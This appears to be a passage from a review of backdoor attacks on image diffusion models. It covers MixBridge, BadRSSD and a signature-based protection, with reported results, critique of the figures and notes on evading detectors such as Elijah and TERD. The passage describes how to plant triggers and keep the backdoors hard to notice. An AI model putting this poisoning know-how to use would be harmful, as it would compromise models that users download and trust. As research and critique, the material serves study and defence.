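A diffusion bridge model starts from a picture instead of pure noise and learns a path to another picture, such as from a low-resolution photograph x_1 to the sharp original x_0. In the version that Qin and colleagues attacked, training mixes the two into an intermediate picture x_t, and the network learns to predict (x_t − x_0)/σ_t, the scaled difference between x_t and x_0. Every user of such a model supplies an input picture, so an attacker can too.

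Planting the backdoor is also simpler. The attacker stamps a patch on some input images and pairs them with chosen images. Qin and colleagues proved that the correct path for this training data leads from each input to its paired image, so ordinary training needs no correction term.

This is hard for a real network to learn, because two inputs that differ only by a small patch must lead to completely different outputs. Qin and colleagues also proved, under an assumption about the network, that a single model trained on several such tasks converges to a geometric mean of their distributions, which may resemble none of the wanted outputs. Their remedy, MixBridge, trains a separate network for each task and adds a router that weights each network's contribution based on the input.

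They tested this on enlarging CelebA faces from 32×32 to 128×128 pixels. The backdoors replaced the face with another person's or with a pornographic image.

| Model | FID on clean inputs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| One network, no backdoor | 72.6 | 0% |
| One network, one backdoor | 132.8 | About 98% |
| One network, three backdoors | 161.4 | 60.9% |
| Four networks, three backdoors | 71.8 | 96.5% |
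| Four networks with evened-out weights | 85.9 | 97.0% |

(For the model with one backdoor, the paper gives an average of 32.8% over all three attacks. As the model never trained on the other two, its rate on its own attack must be about three times that.)

The second row matters most for who could plant the backdoor. Plain poisoning of a single bridge model gives a reliable backdoor, but it worsens clean quality so much that a user who checked FID would notice. The four-network model avoids this, although the comparison favors it because it has four times as many networks as the clean baseline, and there is no clean four-network model to compare it with. The router also tends to give nearly all the weight to one network, which would show an inspector where the backdoor is. Adding a loss to even out the weights accounts for the higher FID in the last row. On ImageNet pictures with missing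 areas, Qin and colleagues report success rates close to 100%.

The same approach can protect a model. Qin, Yang and colleagues (*GoodDiffusion*, 2026) trained bridge models that work properly only when the input carries a hidden signature, and otherwise return a warning image. They showed that someone who steals the weights and has some inputs with their correct outputs can recover a fixed signature by optimisation. Finding a malicious trigger is harder because the defender doesn't know which output to search for.

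### BadRSSD and learned representations

Some diffusion models are used mainly to turn pictures into compact numerical representations, which another program can use to classify them. The models learn these representations by learning to remove noise. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor in the representations, assuming an attacker who has the pretrained model and some unlabelled pictures but cannot see the user's own data. The trigger is a small patch of random noise in the corner of the input picture, so anyone who submits a picture can use it.

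The model cuts a picture into squares and compresses each from 768 numbers to 48 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It adds noise to the compressed code and learns to recover the picture. For triggered pictures, the attack moves the code onto the target's code and penalises differences between the final image and the target. Another loss term pushes the representations of different pictures apart, so that the backdoor is less likely to leave a visible cluster.

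The published formula for the first step takes the triggered picture's code and adds the difference between it and the target's code. The result is the target's code, which contains nothing about the trigger for the network to learn from. The implementation must therefore pass on some information about the trigger that the formula omits.

Wang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time at a 5% poison rate, using a model pretrained on ImageNet and then applied to CelebA-HQ faces. Accuracy on clean pictures was 84.9%, compared with 85.6% without the attack. But the MSE between triggered outputs and the target was 0.121, a typical error of about 0.35 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. BadDiffusion had a similar average error when it hit its target only about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues also describe the target as only partly formed at 5% poison in their CIFAR-10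 and ImageNet examples. The 94.7% therefore probably counts triggered pictures that a classifier put in the target's class, rather than close copies of the target.

They also report that Elijah detected only 5% of these backdoors at that poison rate, and that TERD detected 7% in a separate test. Both defences search for a pattern added to the initial noise, but the trigger was elsewhere.

### How far the evidence reaches

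Most tests of noise triggers used CIFAR-10 or face images of at most 256×256 pixels, and some were run on latent diffusion models. *TooBad*, one of the newest attacks, still uses CIFAR-10 as its main benchmark. *VillanDiffusion* derived a loss for noise triggers in text-to-image models, but its Stable Diffusion experiments used only caption triggers.

Attacks through the input picture have been tested somewhat further. DIFF2, MixBridge and BadRSSD were all tested on 256×256 ImageNet pictures, where DIFF2's targeted success rate against one classifier was 70.2%.

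None of these experiments tests a noise trigger on a large text-to-image or video generator like those people use in 2026. In such a model, the text prompt guides every step, so a noise trigger would have to override it. Li, Ma and Cheng did get an inpainting model to produce output that didn't follow its text prompt, but they put the trigger in the input photograph rather than the noise.

The argument that attackers would do this outside a laboratory is based on opportunity. Chou and colleagues point to Waifu Diffusion, a third-party version of Stable Diffusion, as a sign that people download modified models. Li and colleagues cite more than 100 malicious models found on Hugging Face. They don't say that any of these contained a diffusion backdoor, and a model file can be malicious simply because it runs harmful code when opened. None of the attack papers documents a backdoored diffusion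 model in public circulation. This is only weak evidence that no such models are circulating, because a working backdoor doesn't show in ordinary use, and with a noise trigger the attacker may be the only person who sees the target.
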